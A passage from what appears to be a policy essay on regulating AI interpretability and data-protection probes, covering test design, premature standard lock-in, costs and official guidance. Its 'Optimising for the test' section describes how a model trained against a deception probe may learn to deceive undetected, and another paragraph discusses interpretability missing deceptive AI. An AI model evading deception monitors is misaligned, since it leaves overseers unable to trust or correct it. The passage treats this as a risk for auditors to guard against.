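The tester could make the same claim about sensitivity with a smaller sample of 299 items if no misses were allowed. But a good probe that misses only 3 items in 1,000 would fail that test about 59% of the time.

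The scoring rule affects how products compete. The conventional classifier found more items than Rakuten's probe only under the looser rule, which counts finding half an item as a success. The stricter rule suits a tool that masks data, because half an address may still identify someone. A tool that only alerts an employee could use the looser rule.

The controls show whether a simpler tool would have done as well, but the clause does not require the operator to switch to it. A stricter committee could make the operator justify using the more complicated tool. Supporters of probes would object that a classifier may cost more to run or perform worse when the messages change.

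The six-month interval is arbitrary. The trigger based on flagged messages could go off every December, when more customers send delivery addresses, and it would miss a change that affects only a small group. An automatic weekly scan would take little effort to run and would fill some of the gap, but it would not replace labelled messages.

Making an operator stop using a tool that fails the standard can do more harm than good. A probe that finds 98% of personal data may fail the clause but still protects customers better than no probe. If the operator has no approved alternative, it has to suspend its service or process the data unprotected. The regulator might instead let the operator keep using the failed probe for 30 days while employees check additional messages.

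### Whether the law should require interpretability

An operator could satisfy this clause without using any interpretability tool. Some researchers and company leaders want developers to study the insides of their models anyway, because black-box tests may miss dangerous faults. They disagree about whether the law should require this.

Dario Amodei argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. But he opposed legally requiring interpretability tests at that stage, because the methods were too immature for lawmakers to know what to require. He favoured light rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could compare them. Amodei's company, Anthropic,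 invests heavily in interpretability research, so it would probably look good in that comparison.

Amodei's proposal is effectively a reporting standard. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also rely heavily on disclosure, but they let developers decide whether to use interpretability.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 post that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools make errors and capture only part of a model's computation, so an examiner who finds no deception cannot conclude there is none. He had similar doubts about black-box methods and recommended interpretability as one layer of protection among several. On this view, a law could reasonably ask developers to include internal evidence in a wider assessment, but not to prove from it that a model is honest. The August 2026 tests support his doubts, since white-box tools did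 not improve predictions about ordinary models.

Sengupta and colleagues want developers to build interpretability into the model from the start. A developer would divide the model into parts that people can inspect separately, keep permanent records of which parts contributed to an output, and track how the model's internal representations develop. An auditor could use the records to check whether a decision rule complied with anti-discrimination law. Insurers could use the same evidence to assess risk, and customers could demand traceable decisions in their contracts.

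They acknowledge that these design constraints trade off against a model's raw capacity, and that the necessary tools and institutions do not exist at scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny. If a law imposed their design today, a court might have to decide whether a model was modular enough without an agreed test.

Lan and colleagues propose that researchers develop guidelines before regulators rely on them. On a shared platform, someone might propose that every circuit study include a particular test and cite experiments in which the test exposed errors. Others could post failed reproductions or show that the test is flawed. An auditing body would consult this debate before adopting the guideline. The guidelines would set only minimum requirements. Nobody should trust the audit system until people have tested it in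 practice.

The platform would preserve negative results that now get lost in private messages and old forum threads. But it depends on volunteers it does not yet have. Lan and colleagues also leave open who would govern the guidelines and how regulators would enforce them. A provider that must comply with the AI Act by December 2027 cannot wait indefinitely for researchers to agree.

Schnurr proposes a more limited requirement for high-risk systems. In his view, information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits could generally be enough for deployers to interpret its output. Regulators would require an interpretable model or an explanation tool only where a sector-specific analysis showed a need for one. He is cautious because models simple enough for people to understand often predict less accurately. The weakness of this approach is that a loan officer may know a model's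 average accuracy but not why it rejected a particular applicant.

A general duty to make a model "interpretable" would be hard to enforce because experts disagree about what the word means. Lawmakers could instead require companies to disclose which diagnostics they ran, what question each was meant to answer and how often each is wrong, which would be much easier to check. They could also require companies that ran no diagnostics to explain why. This would give developers a reason to consider interpretability without forcing them to use a tool that adds nothing.

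### Premature lock-in

The Commission cited the quality management standard almost four years after drafting its request. Natural language autoencoders appeared only five months before that citation. If a committee had chosen one interpretability tool at the start, researchers might have moved on to newer ones before it finished, and companies would have had to keep running the old tool to retain their presumption of conformity.

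Waiting has drawbacks too, since late standards already contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties. A committee can reduce the risk by putting the required performance in the main text and the accepted methods in an annex that it reviews every year. It can also accept any new method that does at least as well on the same test. But the Commission cites a particular version of a standard, so a revised annex may need a new citation before it has the same legal effect.

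### Optimising for the test

Once a company knows the test, it can train its tool to pass without making it better in use. Keeping the test messages secret and replacing them regularly helps prevent this. A company can also retake the test until its tool passes. If an inadequate probe has a 5% chance of passing on a fresh sample, its chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A standard should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the tester to report all of them.

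If a developer uses a white-box diagnostic such as a deception probe to reward or penalise a model during training, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe does not detect. The probe's score would then improve even though the model still deceived. An auditor can keep a separate probe that the developer never uses in training. But two probes built from similar examples may share weaknesses, so the auditor should also test the model's behaviour.

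### The cost to small providers

If one message in ten contains personal data, the tester in the specimen clause must label about 30,000 messages to find 3,000 items. If two people each label every message, at 30 seconds a message, they will need 500 hours in total. A large retailer can afford this, but a small online shop might give up the AI system or choose a supplier that promises compliance but provides no evidence.

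The supplier could pay for one full test and share the result with all its customers. ETSI's specification lets the assessment of a finished system include a supplier's results for its own component. The shop would then need only a small check on its own messages, which would matter most if its customers write in a language that the supplier hardly tested. Schnurr recommends shared templates and standard test datasets for individual sectors, which would also lower costs. A public test set becomes less useful as developers train on it, so an independent body would have to keep some of the test data secret.

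### Weak tools in official guidance

A regulator can also lend its authority to a tool that does not work. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed AI governance tools ranging from questionnaires to testing software, most of them published by governments and international organisations. Some of these tools included unsuitable or "off-label" uses of measurement methods, meaning uses outside the context the methods were designed for. Without checks on their accuracy and effectiveness, such tools could create false confidence or new problems.

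The same could easily happen to a diagnostic. If official guidance recommended SHAP under the broad heading of "explainability", a bank might present a chart of one customer's score as proof that its model does not discriminate. The model could still treat women differently in cases the chart does not cover.

Kaye and Dixon recommend that anyone who publishes such guidance should document, review and audit each tool before including it. Publishers should also prevent conflicts of interest and check that the tool does what the policy requires. An entry for a diagnostic could list the question the diagnostic answers, the kinds of model on which independent testers have measured its errors, and the uses for which nobody has tested it. The publisher should also name an office that can withdraw the entry. For example, if a regulator recommended a personal-data probe because it did well on artificial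 messages, that office could remove the recommendation as soon as the probe failed on real ones.
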